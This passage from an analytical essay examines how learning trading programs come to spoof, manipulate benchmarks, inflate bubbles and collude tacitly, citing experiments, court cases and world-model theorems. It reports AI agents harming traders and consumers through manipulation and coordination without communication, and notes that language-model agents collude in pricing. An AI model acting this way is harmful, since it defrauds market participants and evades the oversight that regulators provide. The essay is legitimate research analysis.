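Zhou and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this type in 2026. Their simulated market has 20,000 small traders who tend to buy after the price has risen. If the price has gone up 10 per cent in five days, each of them buys with probability 0.64 and otherwise sells. A single large program decides each day how much to buy and how much to sell. An evolutionary method adjusted the program's 530 parameters to maximise its return after 2,000 trading days.

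The trained program repeated a cycle of about 222 days. It bought for 26 days, bought and sold simultaneously for 38, sold gradually for 130, and then waited 28 days for the price to recover. Its average return was 37.7 per cent, or only about 4 per cent a year. A smaller program that received only the price and its own holdings did almost as well, with a best return of 50 per cent compared with the first program's 51.

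Zhou and colleagues gave their simulated market two features that helped the program. Buying and selling at the same time automatically pushed the price up, and the small traders reacted only half as strongly to price changes while the program was selling. Removing either feature hardly changed the return. But the researchers removed them only after training the program, so we don't know whether it would have found the same strategy without them.

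It is also unclear how much the 20,000 followers mattered. In a simplified version of the equations, their demand was less than a hundredth of the program's. Removing it entirely reduced the price swings only slightly, from 2.27 to 2.17 per cent. The square-root impact formula may therefore have contributed more to the cycles than followers chasing the price did, which makes the experiment weaker evidence of momentum ignition than it first appears.

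### Losing money on trades to move a benchmark

A program can also profit from a distorted price even if no other trader follows it, as long as it holds contracts that depend on that price. Many contracts pay out according to a *benchmark*, a published figure such as the average price of a day's trades. The best-known benchmark scandal involved LIBOR, an interest rate calculated from banks' own estimates of their borrowing costs, which some banks misreported. A benchmark based on completed trades is harder to falsify, because somebody has to make the trades.

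A program may still profit from overpaying for a share if it holds contracts tied to a benchmark based on the average price. Suppose nine shares trade at $100 each and the program buys a tenth for $105, raising the average to $100.50. It overpays by $5, but if its contracts pay $100 for every dollar the benchmark rises, it gains $50 on them.

Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) studied benchmark manipulation in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, using a simulated market with one manipulator and many zero-intelligence traders. In an earlier version of the work, *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* by Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, the manipulator followed a simple rule. The later study added manipulators trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks in place of a table of Q-values. The manipulator earned less from trading than it would have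 by trading honestly, but much more from its contracts.

The traders as a group also earned less from trading, presumably because some shares no longer went to those who valued them most. But their total gain, including the manipulator's contracts, rose. The money came from whoever held the other side of those contracts, outside the market. In the example above, that person loses $50 without trading any shares.

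The manipulator did not need to deceive the zero-intelligence traders in this market, who had no stake in the benchmark. The researchers gave it contracts and included their value in its reward, so it had a strong incentive to move the price. It had to learn how to do this through trading, but the task is simpler than spoofing because the program only has to affect an average. Any program that trades an asset and is also rewarded for contracts tied to the asset's price has the same incentive, even if its owner is unaware of it.

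### Byrd's spoofing program

Byrd's program was the simple Q-learner described earlier, with seven yes-or-no conditions and six actions. He gave it no fake orders and no outside contracts. It faced the same opponents as his hand-written spoofer: 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 value traders with their own valuations, and ten fast imbalance traders.

Byrd first trained a restricted version of the program that could only buy immediately, sell everything or do nothing. It earned an average of $405 a day. He then let the program place bids slightly below the market and cancel them. For each bid size he ran ten experiments, each with ten days of training and ten days of testing. The table shows average daily profits in dollars.

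| Version of the program | Program | Fastest imbalance trader | Other nine imbalance traders, each | Value traders, each | Zero-intelligence traders, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bids or cancellations | 405 | 2,123 | −1,776 | −32 | 59 |
| Bids for 750 shares | 23,644 | 63,851 | −118,565 | 466 | 1,493 |
| Bids for 1,000 shares | 100,450 | 20,455 | −293,520 | 1,223 | 3,818 |
| Bids for 1,500 shares | 120,997 | −101,012 | −546,697 | 2,068 | 7,732 |
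| Bids for 2,500 shares | 61,764 | −214,718 | −756,587 | 3,413 | 10,510 |

With bids of 1,500 shares, the program earned about 300 times as much as the restricted version. It also earned more than Byrd's hand-written spoofer, which averaged $88,985. A recognizer trained on that spoofer's orders scored the program's behaviour at 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.842 for a fixed spoofing policy and 0 for an honest one.

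The program could not see the imbalance that its bids created, and its table did not include the imbalance traders who then raised the price. But its profit target tended to become attainable after it placed a bid, and over many trials this raised the value it assigned to bidding while it held shares.

The program's profit peaked when its fake bids were for 1,500 shares, although the harm to the imbalance traders kept growing with larger bids. The program also had rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when another trader accepted the fake bids. When this happens, a larger bid leaves the program with more unwanted shares, which may explain the lower profit at 2,500.

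#### Where the money went

At a bid size of 1,500 shares, the ten imbalance traders together lost about $5 million a day. The program gained $121,000 of that, roughly 2 per cent, and almost all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the order book.

Byrd's explanation, that the imbalance traders had been exploiting these thousand traders before the spoofing began, doesn't fit his figures well. In the market without spoofing, nine of the ten imbalance traders were already losing about $1,800 a day, and only the fastest made money. A simpler explanation is that the fake bids led the imbalance traders to buy at inflated prices, usually from someone other than the program, which had only a fixed holding to sell.

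Together, the 500 zero-intelligence traders, whose orders are random, made about $3.9 million a day from a scheme they had no part in. Looking for the biggest winner may therefore not identify the manipulator.

#### How much Byrd supplied

Nobody told the program to spoof, but the whole strategy was within easy reach. Byrd had already written a spoofing policy using the same conditions and actions, to make sure that it would be profitable:

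1. Buy when the price is low.
2. While holding shares, place a bid slightly below the market.
3. If the market moves, cancel the bid and place a fresh one.
4. Sell everything when the price reaches the profit target or the loss limit.
5. Cancel any remaining bids.

Each step is one of the actions available to the program. The third step cancels a bid and places a new one, and one of the seven conditions indicates when this is needed. A spoofer needs this action to stay near the best price, though an honest buyer might also use it to keep a bid up to date. Byrd also set the size of the bids and their distance from the market, so the program did not have to discover that a bid must be large to have much effect.

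The program was also faster than the imbalance traders. Its messages took 33 billionths of a second to reach the exchange, while theirs took at least 600 times as long, so it could cancel a bid or sell its shares before they could respond to the latest change.

The result is still not trivial, because the same menu allowed honest trading, and Byrd had confirmed that an honest policy also made money, about $517 a day. The program had to learn that bidding for more shares was worthwhile just when its goal was to sell the ones it had. But a program that chose its own order sizes and prices from thousands of possibilities would have had a much harder search, and Byrd's experiment doesn't show whether it would succeed.

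### Would a learning program spoof on Nasdaq?

In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023) worked out the best strategy for a market maker and asked when it would include spoofing, rather than relying on watching one program learn. They reasoned that any successful learning method would arrive at that strategy.

Cartea and colleagues' market maker places orders at the best bid and the best ask. Its strategy depends on how many shares it holds and whether the order book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. Its objective is profit minus a penalty for holding a large inventory. None of its actions is labelled as spoofing, but the researchers count a sequence as spoofing if the market maker places a large order and then, at the next step, an order on the opposite side.

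Suppose the market maker holds 100 shares too many and the book is neutral. It could offer them for sale immediately. Or it could first place a large bid, which makes the book buy-heavy and draws in buyers, and then offer the shares with a better chance of selling them. But somebody may sell to the large bid first, which leaves the market maker with even more shares. The market maker will take the first option if its objective strongly discourages holding inventory, but may take the second if the objective is more lenient.

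Cartea and colleagues derived conditions under which spoofing is a market maker's best strategy at some level of tolerance for inventory risk. Every Nasdaq stock they examined met the conditions. The more inventory risk the market maker accepted, the more often the best strategy included spoofing. A narrower spread made spoofing less attractive, because the market maker could then get rid of its shares cheaply with a market order.

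In some of these cases, the market maker can profit if its large order trades. If somebody sells to its large bid, it can quickly resell the shares in the buy-heavy market and earn the spread. This pattern fits the paper's definition of spoofing, which depends on the sequence of orders, but not the usual one, which requires an order that the trader intends to cancel. A court that applied the usual definition might find nothing illegal.

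Traders seem to respond strongly to the book. In the Nasdaq data for April 2023, orders to buy Apple shares immediately arrived almost nine times as often when the book was buy-heavy as when it was sell-heavy. The average order was less than half as large when the book was buy-heavy, but buyers still took more shares in total. The same was true of Amazon, Cisco and Intel but not of Microsoft or Tesla, where orders were so much smaller that buyers took less than half as many shares. Cartea and colleagues describe the larger total as the general pattern, despite these two exceptions in their figures. Their argument depends mainly on another finding they report, that an offer to sell was most likely to trade when the book was buy-heavy.

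A harder problem is that the data show how people trade when the order book tilts without fake orders. Good news might both fill the book with bids and attract eager buyers, so a fake bid without the news might attract fewer of them. Cartea and colleagues allow for fake orders that sometimes fail to tilt the book, but they assume that any tilt has its usual effect. Michael Coscia's profits suggest that some of this effect is real, but it could be smaller than the ordinary data imply.

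Even if the best strategy includes spoofing, a real program may not find it. The program that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained fell far short of the best known strategy, even in a much simpler market. Cartea and colleagues identify the strategy that perfect learning would reach, and Byrd shows an actual program learning to spoof in a market that made this easy, but neither result covers an actual program in a real market.

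### Traders who never adapt

The simulated victims followed fixed rules. With bids of 1,500 shares, each of the nine slower imbalance traders in Byrd's market lost more than half a million dollars a day on average but kept trading the same way. A real firm would probably have switched its program off on the first morning. It could also retrain its prediction model to give less weight to bids that tend to disappear, and the learning program would then have to find another strategy that worked.

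Adaptation should shrink the profit, though not necessarily to zero, as the model of Williams and Skrzypacz showed. Coscia's programs made around $28,000 per trading day. Byrd's program made more than four times as much in a single simulated stock, which suggests that its opponents were easier to fool than real traders.

The more recent experiments share this limitation. In the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, for instance, the 20,000 small traders never stop following the price. Researchers have also begun to study agents built on language models, as in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025).

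No public case has yet shown a program learning on its own to manipulate a real market. In the American cases described earlier, people designed or ordered the strategy. The dispute between India's regulator and Jane Street is about the purpose of the firm's trades, not whether a program learned to manipulate the market on its own.

The lack of a known case may mean that such programs are rare in live trading, that firms restrict what they can do, or that real markets offer them too little profit. It may also mean that nobody has recognized one. An exchange can see from its records that a trader repeatedly places large bids and cancels them, but not whether a person wrote that strategy or a program learned it in training.

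## Collusion without agreement or communication

In most of these experiments, one program manipulated the market alone. Several programs can also raise their profits together by competing less than they could. *Algorithmic collusion* means that pricing or trading programs keep profits above the competitive level, with or without an agreement.

High prices alone don't show collusion. The only petrol station in a mountain village can charge more than a station in a city, and heating oil costs more in a cold winter however hard its suppliers compete. Collusion requires profits above the competitive level, which is what firms earn when each does the best it can for itself in the current round, given what the others are doing. Dou and colleagues add a second condition, that each firm or trader could gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by deviating from the group's behaviour. The village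 station doesn't meet this condition because it has no rivals.

Some economists want a stricter definition of collusion, which requires that a scheme of rewards and punishments keeps prices high. This definition excludes programs that earn high profits only because they never learned that undercutting is profitable.

### Two traders who hold back

Suppose two traders know that an asset is underpriced by $12. Each unit either trader buys raises the price by $1, and for simplicity, both pay the final price.

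| Units bought | Price rise | Profit per unit | First trader earns | Second trader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | $8 | $4 | $16 | $16 |
| 3 and 3 | $6 | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| 4.5 and 3 | $7.50 | $4.50 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

Buying 4 units each is the competitive outcome, because neither trader can do better by changing only their own order. A cartel would have each trader buy 3. But if one trader buys 3, the other does best by buying 4.5, so the cartel outcome can last only if something deters cheating.

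If the traders meet only once, nothing deters cheating. If they meet repeatedly, the victim can punish the cheat by going back to buying 4 units, and the cheat's best response is then to buy 4 as well. In each round of punishment, the cheat earns $2 less than if both traders had kept to restraint. Cheating gained $2.25, so one round is too little to deter it and two are enough, provided the victim notices the cheating.

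This kind of restraint is almost the opposite of momentum ignition, because the traders profit by moving the price less. One trader with the same information and no rival would buy 6 units and stop, and nobody would call that manipulation. The profit comes from knowing what the asset is worth, so it would not be manipulation under the test that Fox and his co-authors proposed either. Restraint leaves the price $6 too low instead of $4. If it also made the market less liquid, it would cause both harms in Kyle and Viswanathan's definition, but that definition also requires an intended scheme. The case for calling collusion manipulation is much stronger when traders jointly push a price away from the asset's value and then trade with the people who follow.

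### Pricing programs and a forced price cut

The best-known experiment on learned collusion concerns shop prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs sell competing products. In each round, each program chose one of 15 prices. A program's state was the pair of prices from the previous round, so its table had 225 states. Only the programs learned. A fixed formula determined how many buyers chose each product, or neither, at any pair of prices.

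In the main experiment, the programs' profits ended up about 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel. With three programs the figure was 64 per cent, and with four it was 56.

To test whether profits were high only because the programs had failed to discover undercutting, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in the next round, and both prices then rose over the following rounds to roughly their earlier levels. In nearly every case, the first program lost more from the forced cut than it gained.

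When the program's last price was high and its rival's was low, the program sets a low price because that price has the highest Q-value in its table for that state, whereas in other states a high price does. Economists call the low-price response punishment, though the table contains no threat or grievance.

### A market where nobody sees the other's orders

Calvano's programs could see each other's prices. A trader usually can't see what a rival bought, only what happened to the price, and other people's orders move the price too. Dou and colleagues asked whether collusion could survive this. They simulated a market in which a new asset appears each round and expires at the end of it, like an option on its last day. Four kinds of trader take part:

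- Two informed speculators, both Q-learning programs, know exactly what the asset will pay.
- Noise traders place random orders.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news about the asset. They buy when its price is below its usual value and sell when the price is above it.
- A market maker sets the price, trying to limit both its own inventory and its pricing errors. It keeps re-estimating how to do this from the last 10,000 rounds.

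A speculator's state consists of the asset's current value, the last asset's value and the last price. With 10 possible values, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, its table holds 46,500 numbers. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, and each run continued until neither program's strategy had changed for a million rounds.

They measured collusion by where profits fell between two benchmarks:

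Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the two-trader example, average profits of $17.50 would score (17.50 − 16)/(18 − 16) = 0.75. Calvano and colleagues used the same measure for their figure of 85 per cent.

#### When there is little noise

When there was little noise, the programs learned what economists call a *price-trigger strategy*. They traded with restraint as long as the last price had moved only moderately in response to the news about the asset. After a larger move, they traded aggressively for a while.

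In the two-trader example, the price rises by $6 if both show restraint and by $7.50 if one of them cheats. If random orders usually shift the price by only a few cents, a rise of $7.50 gives the cheat away. Economists had worked out in the 1980s that cartels could police themselves like this, but with rational members who understood the scheme. Dou and colleagues offer an informal account of how programs without that understanding arrive at the same behaviour:

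1. Early in training both programs act mostly at random, and aggressive orders earn the most against a random opponent.
2. As random actions become rarer, both programs trade aggressively. This is less profitable against an opponent doing the same, so the Q-values of aggressive orders fall towards the competitive level.
3. Occasional random actions reveal that restraint pays better in rounds that follow a moderate price move.
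4. Once both programs show restraint in that state, the price again moves moderately, so the same state comes up again.
5. After a large price move, aggressive orders still have the highest Q-values. The programs therefore trade aggressively, and this serves as the punishment.

Noise traders can set off a punishment too. If they happen to buy heavily in the same round as the speculators, the price jumps as it would if somebody had cheated.

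#### When there is a lot of noise

If random orders shift the price by $10 or $20, traders can't detect the extra $1.50 shift caused by a cheat, so price triggers stop working. Dou and colleagues proved that rational traders could not sustain a price-trigger cartel under these conditions. Their learning programs still earned more than the competitive profit, but through a much less sophisticated mechanism.

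Suppose random orders push the price up or down by $10 with equal probability, and the other trader buys 3 units. Buying 4 units then earns $60 or loses $20, for an average gain of $20. Buying 3 earns $48 or loses $12, for an average gain of $18. The larger order earns more on average, but its results vary more.

A program has to estimate these averages from its own experience. After a run of bad luck, the Q-value of buying 4 may fall below that of buying 3. The program then stops buying 4, so the estimate stays too low unless a random action corrects it. After a run of good luck, the program keeps buying 4, and the next results bring the estimate back down. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates. Large orders have the most variable results, so the program drops them most often.

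Dou and colleagues call this *over-pruning*. When both programs do it, each benefits because the other trades cautiously. The researchers describe price triggers as collusion through "artificial intelligence" and over-pruning as collusion through "artificial stupidity".

According to Goldstein, profits were above the competitive level when noise was low and when it was high, but not in between. Presumably the middle range has too much noise for price triggers and too little for severe over-pruning. Price triggers also need plenty of information-insensitive investors. With too few, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from orders. The speculators then have to trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know, and the price reveals little about whether either of them cheated.

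#### Who pays

Both kinds of collusion made the simulated market less liquid and its prices less accurate. But when Dou and colleagues varied one feature of the market at a time, the two kinds responded differently.

| | Price triggers | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
| More speculators | Less collusion | Less collusion |
| More weight on future profits | More collusion | Little effect |
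| Main losers | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |

Punishment deters only programs that give weight to profits in later rounds, whereas bad luck distorts a short-sighted program's estimates just as easily as any other's. This difference is good evidence that the two mechanisms are distinct.

The information-insensitive investors respond to the price, but this does not protect them. After good news they sell to the speculators because the price has risen above its usual level. In the two-trader example, sellers sell 8 units under competition, each at $4 below its value, and 6 units under collusion, each at $6 below its value, so their total loss rises from $32 to $36 even though they sell less. The noise traders do not respond to the price at all. Like the victims in Byrd's market, neither group learns from its losses.

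### Inflating a price together

The programs in this first paper did not plan ahead. Dou, Goldstein and Ji added a planning module for a second paper. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026) describes a market with informed speculators, positive-feedback investors, and arbitrageurs who bet against mispriced assets but have limited means to do so.

Goldstein describes how the planning programs learned to buy together when good news raised the asset's value, pushing the price well above that value. They then sold what they had bought, and the price fell back to the asset's true value. The programs profited at the expense of the positive-feedback investors. The programs without planning did not produce this pattern.

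Inflating a price together is harder than holding back together. One of the two obstacles Dou identifies is that the incentive to cheat grows once a large bubble has formed. In an invented example, two programs have pushed a $100 share up to $110 and hold 10 shares each. Every share sold lowers the price by 50 cents. If both wait a day, followers will raise the price to $111. Selling all 20 shares together will then push it down to $101, so each program will get an average of $106 a share, or $1,060. A program that sells alone today pushes the price from $110 to $105 and gets $1,075, which is $15 more. If each program held 20 shares, the gain from selling early would be $80.

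The other obstacle is weak punishment. If one program doesn't join in the buying, no large bubble forms, so its partner has no bubble to burst in retaliation. In the first paper, by contrast, the partner could always take away the profits from restraint by trading aggressively.

The programs overcame both obstacles without communicating, by using what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. Goldstein says these rules resemble the earlier price triggers, but that sustaining a whole price path requires more than the earlier triggers did. When feedback trading was strong, the programs settled on strategies that created bubbles and made the market considerably more fragile.

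This is the clearest case so far of collusion that is also manipulation, because the programs profit from a price movement that they cause and, since they plan, can anticipate. However, the followers were built into the market, as in the earlier pump-and-dump experiments, and the evidence that real investors chase prices strongly enough for this to work is mixed. In related work presented at the American Economic Association's January conference session *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026), the same three economists reported that learning programs could also coordinate on correcting mispriced assets, which steadies the market. Whether the programs stabilized prices or rode bubbles depended on the market they traded in.

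### Do the simulations carry over?

Goldstein argues that experiments on programs are more credible than experiments on people because a program has no awareness of being in a laboratory. The premise is true, but a program's strategy also depends on the market around it, and the simulated market leaves out a great deal.

#### Training takes too long

The programs in the first paper needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. If a new option expired every minute of every American trading day, 20 million rounds would take about 200 years. Shop prices have the same problem on a smaller scale, since half a million hourly changes would take 57 years.

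Dou and colleagues reply that nobody would train such a program in a live market. Hedge funds often train execution programs in simulated markets first, much as carmakers train self-driving cars. This answers the objection about time, but a program trained against simulated rivals will later meet rivals that other firms trained separately. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) took pricing programs that had learned to collude and tested them outside the setting in which they had trained. Collusion consistently broke down, and the programs set competitive prices. They had apparently learned the behavior of one particular partner. Collusion did survive when the researchers restricted the programs' strategies.

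The objection has less force for programs built on language models, which have colluded in pricing experiments without any such training.

#### The programs have only failed to learn

Over-pruning is a failure to learn, and some economists suspect that much of the collusion in other simulations is too. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, 2022) compared two ways for a pricing program to update its table. Programs that updated only the entry for the price they had just charged ended up with prices well above competitive levels, while programs that also calculated what every other price would have earned ended up close to competitive levels.

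Dou and colleagues point out that the second method requires knowing how the market works, which traders often don't, and that a wrong model would mislead the program. They also accept that over-pruning may not count as collusion in Calvano's sense, but argue that it is just as robust as price-trigger collusion and harms the market in much the same ways.

That seems right about the harm, but the cause matters for how long the high profits would last. A firm that fixed its program's over-pruning could trade more aggressively and take profits from its rivals, so competition between firms should gradually reduce this kind of collusion. A better program has less to gain against a working price trigger, because its rivals respond to the aggressive trading. Failed learning also cannot easily explain Calvano's forced price cut, which the other program responded to in the next round.

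#### The programs are identical

In the main experiments, all the speculators used the same learning method with the same settings, whereas real firms hire different engineers and guard their code. Dou and colleagues say that this similarity helps both kinds of collusion but is not essential, and that real trading systems often share the same underlying models.

They also let each program choose its own learning rate. A slower rate gives more accurate estimates, and a program could gain by switching to one while its rivals did not. But the programs tended to settle on faster, less accurate rates that kept everyone's profits high. They could choose only from a short list of settings, whereas a trading firm that suspects its rivals are trading too cautiously can write a different program.

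### Evidence from real markets

Nobody has publicly shown learning programs colluding in a live financial market, though human dealers have done so. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in most of the heavily traded NASDAQ shares they examined almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. Soon after newspapers covered the finding, dealers in several of the largest shares began using odd eighths, and their spreads fell by about half. Investigators later obtained recordings of dealers pressing one another to keep to the convention. Learning programs would leave no such recordings, and most of the evidence about them comes from markets for ordinary goods.

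#### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities, so researchers have an unusually complete record. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) used it in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

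Profit margins rose by about 9 per cent at stations that adopted the software and had competitors nearby, but did not rise at those without local competition. In places with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by 28 per cent if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

If the software had merely helped stations to judge demand, the isolated stations should have gained too. The delay also fits programs that gradually learn not to undercut each other. But Assad and colleagues could not inspect the software, so they cannot rule out that its designers made it less likely to start price wars. Stations might also have adopted it when they already expected margins to rise. The researchers tried to allow for this by using each brand's overall rate of adoption, which local conditions should hardly affect.

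The study appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024 and remains the best field evidence that pricing programs can weaken competition without an agreement. The official records contain prices but not sales, so they don't show whether drivers bought less petrol or went elsewhere.

#### RealPage and American rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company, alleging that it collected confidential data from competing landlords and used the data to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage's customers knowingly gave their data to the same firm, whereas Calvano's programs had no common adviser and saw only each other's public prices. Lawyers call an arrangement like RealPage's a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the supplier as the hub. It is much easier to bring under a law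 that requires an agreement than what Calvano's programs did.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found that buildings using pricing software raised rents faster in good times, which left more flats empty, and cut them faster in bad times, which filled more flats. Landlords pricing efficiently and independently could also produce this pattern, but in Calder-Wang and Kim's tests the rents fitted coordination better than independent pricing. They estimated that coordination cost about $25 a month for each affected flat. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated $70 in December 2024, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

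RealPage denied wrongdoing. In November 2025 it and the Department of Justice filed a proposed settlement, under which the company would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents. It could train its models on such data only if the data were at least a year old. The settlement included no fine and no admission of guilt. In separate lawsuits by tenants, more than two dozen property companies had agreed by October 2025 to pay over $141 million in total.

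#### Amazon's Nessie

Amazon's Nessie program raised prices without any arrangement with other shops. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which sued Amazon in September 2023, alleges that Nessie predicted which price increases other online shops would follow, made those increases, and kept the prices up once the others had followed. Many of those shops used programs that matched Amazon's prices automatically.

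Nessie needed a record of how rivals' prices had responded before, but no model of what anyone at those shops wanted. It resembles momentum ignition in this way, with price-matching programs in place of trend followers. Shoppers bore the cost because they kept buying. According to the FTC, they bought more than eight million items at prices set by Nessie in April 2018 alone, for nearly $194 million, and the program earned Amazon over $1 billion in extra profit. The FTC also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off during its Prime Day sales and the Christmas season, when shoppers and journalists were watching prices more closely. If so, someone at Amazon thought shoppers might react if they noticed the higher prices.

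Amazon says Nessie was meant to stop its price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, that it did not work as intended, and that the company scrapped it years ago. The FTC says Amazon stopped using it in 2019 but has since considered bringing it back. In 2024 a federal judge in Seattle refused to dismiss the claim about Nessie, and the court later set the trial for February 2027.

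## Whether such programs have a model of other minds after all

A trading program might contain a record of which actions are profitable, a prediction of how prices or traders respond, or a model of minds. The differences matter most when other traders change their behavior, for example if they start ignoring unfilled bids after an exchange warns that somebody is placing fake bids for a certain share.

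| What the program has | Example | What happens after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| A record of which actions pay | Bidding while holding shares is worth $2.27 | It keeps bidding until repeated failures lower that value |
| A prediction of how prices or traders respond | A bid for 1,500 shares raises the price by a cent six times in ten | It keeps predicting a rise until it has data on bids that failed |
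| A model of minds | Traders who see the bid think that others want to buy | If it can read the warning, it can expect the next bid to fail |

Much of the research on this question is about "world models". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is ambiguous and can refer to video generators, simulators, or models that predict what an action will do. Any of these could leave out what people believe.

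The case for manipulation without a model of minds can be set out as an argument:

1. The learning programs have no model of minds.
2. They find strategies that are profitable only because others react.
3. In real markets, some of those others are people.
4. Therefore a program can change people's behaviour for gain without a model of minds.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

The table in Byrd's spoofing program holds only estimates of profit, so the first premise seems easy to check. But a program might contain a model that nobody deliberately put there, and a well-known theorem seems to imply that any successful program must contain one.

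Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, studied regulators, which act to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does. They measured steadiness by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcome becomes less predictable. They proved that, among regulators that keep entropy as low as possible, the simplest always respond to the same state of the system with the same action. They called this mapping from states to actions a model of the system.

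Conant and Ashby's sense of "model" is very weak. Suppose a broker sells 100 shares to its customers, and its hedging program immediately buys 100 shares to replace them. When customers sell 50 shares to the broker, the program sells 50. The broker's holdings never change, so the program is a perfect regulator, and its orders depend only on what the customers do. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the program is a model of the customers, even though it would place the same orders whatever their reasons for trading.

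Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator could just copy its input and still count as a model. Conant and Ashby's proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly. They acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they considered these unnecessarily complex.

The theorem is also about steadiness, and trading programs pursue profit. A program that lost exactly $100 every day would regulate its profits perfectly.

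Wentworth adds conditions under which a regulator does need an internal model. It has to make the best possible decisions, its information has to arrive in stages, and it has to store as little as possible between them. The later information must also determine which of many different tasks the regulator faces. Storing an estimate of the system's state then prepares it for all of them with the least storage. Byrd's program has only one task, and Byrd decided what it would store.

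*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever an agent keeps a system within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which it updates as new inputs arrive. The beliefs may be trivial, for instance that the environment is in one of the states the agent can handle. They also depend on the observer as much as on the agent, and another observer might attribute different ones. An observer could therefore describe the spoofing program as believing that its bid will raise the price. But this would be a belief about what others think only if the observer had already chosen to describe the market in terms of what others think.

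### What a general agent must have learned

More recent theorems use a more demanding idea of a model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. Their proof works backwards from the agent's choices to what it has learned.

Suppose a program predicts whether a share will rise or fall after a large bid appears, and the share rises 70 per cent of the time. Researchers tell the program that in a fraction f of cases, somebody will force the price down regardless. The probability of a rise is then 0.7 × (1 − f), which falls below one half when f exceeds 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If the program switches its prediction at that point, the researchers can work out the 70 per cent without observing the market.

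In almost all environments, an agent that responded perfectly to every change of this kind would contain enough information to reconstruct the causes of its success or failure, including causes it cannot observe. If traders' expectations move prices, a program that could adapt to any change in those expectations must have learned how they affect prices. This is a good reason to think a sufficiently adaptable trading program would need something like a model of minds.

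The theorem assumes that the agent can handle a very wide range of changes without retraining, and Byrd's program is nowhere near this adaptable. It has no input that could signal a change, and Byrd tested it in the same kind of market in which he had trained it. The 2024 theorem also does not cover decisions that affect the environment, and all manipulation affects the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction but still requires agents to be robust. An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), assumes access to the best policy for every possible mixture of changes.

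*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goals of agents that can follow multi-step instructions, instead of varying their environment. Suppose researchers offer a trading agent a choice between two goals. It can press button A and then try to have at most k of its next 100 bids raise the price, or press button B and try to have more than k do so. If bids raise the price 60 per cent of the time, a competent agent will press B when k is 50 and A when k is 70. Researchers can estimate the 60 per cent by finding the k at which the agent switches.

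Let P be the probability that an action leads to a particular next state. Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can pursue, and let δ be the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. The error in the estimate of P is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P at 0.6 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 for 11-step goals and 0.07 for 101-step goals. An agent that can pursue longer goals must therefore have learned a more accurate model.

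This theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of an environment whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to partly hidden environments and to agents that sometimes act at random. These extensions bring the theorem closer to trading, but the agent must still be able to pursue many goals. Byrd's program has a single goal, and nobody can give it another, such as pushing the price down twice and then up once.

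Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate results of its actions need not learn a world model. This result doesn't apply to Byrd's program either, because the program gives weight to later profits.

#### One fixed goal

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) comes closer to the case of a narrow trading program. It considers an agent with one fixed reward. If every possible environment is equally likely at first, learning which policy is best provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, for n states and m actions.

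With Byrd's 128 states and six actions, this comes to about 331 bits, just enough to list one action for each state. A complete predictive model of the same environment would contain 97,536 separate probabilities. The comparison is only illustrative, because Byrd's program sees only part of the market and its policy may not be optimal. The values in its table may also contain more information than its choices do.

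Even a narrow learner's choices therefore contain some information about how its market responds, and a researcher who knew its goal could use them to rule out many possible markets. But the program has no procedure for turning its table into predictions. Richens and colleagues make a similar distinction about their theorem, which proves that a policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses it to plan.

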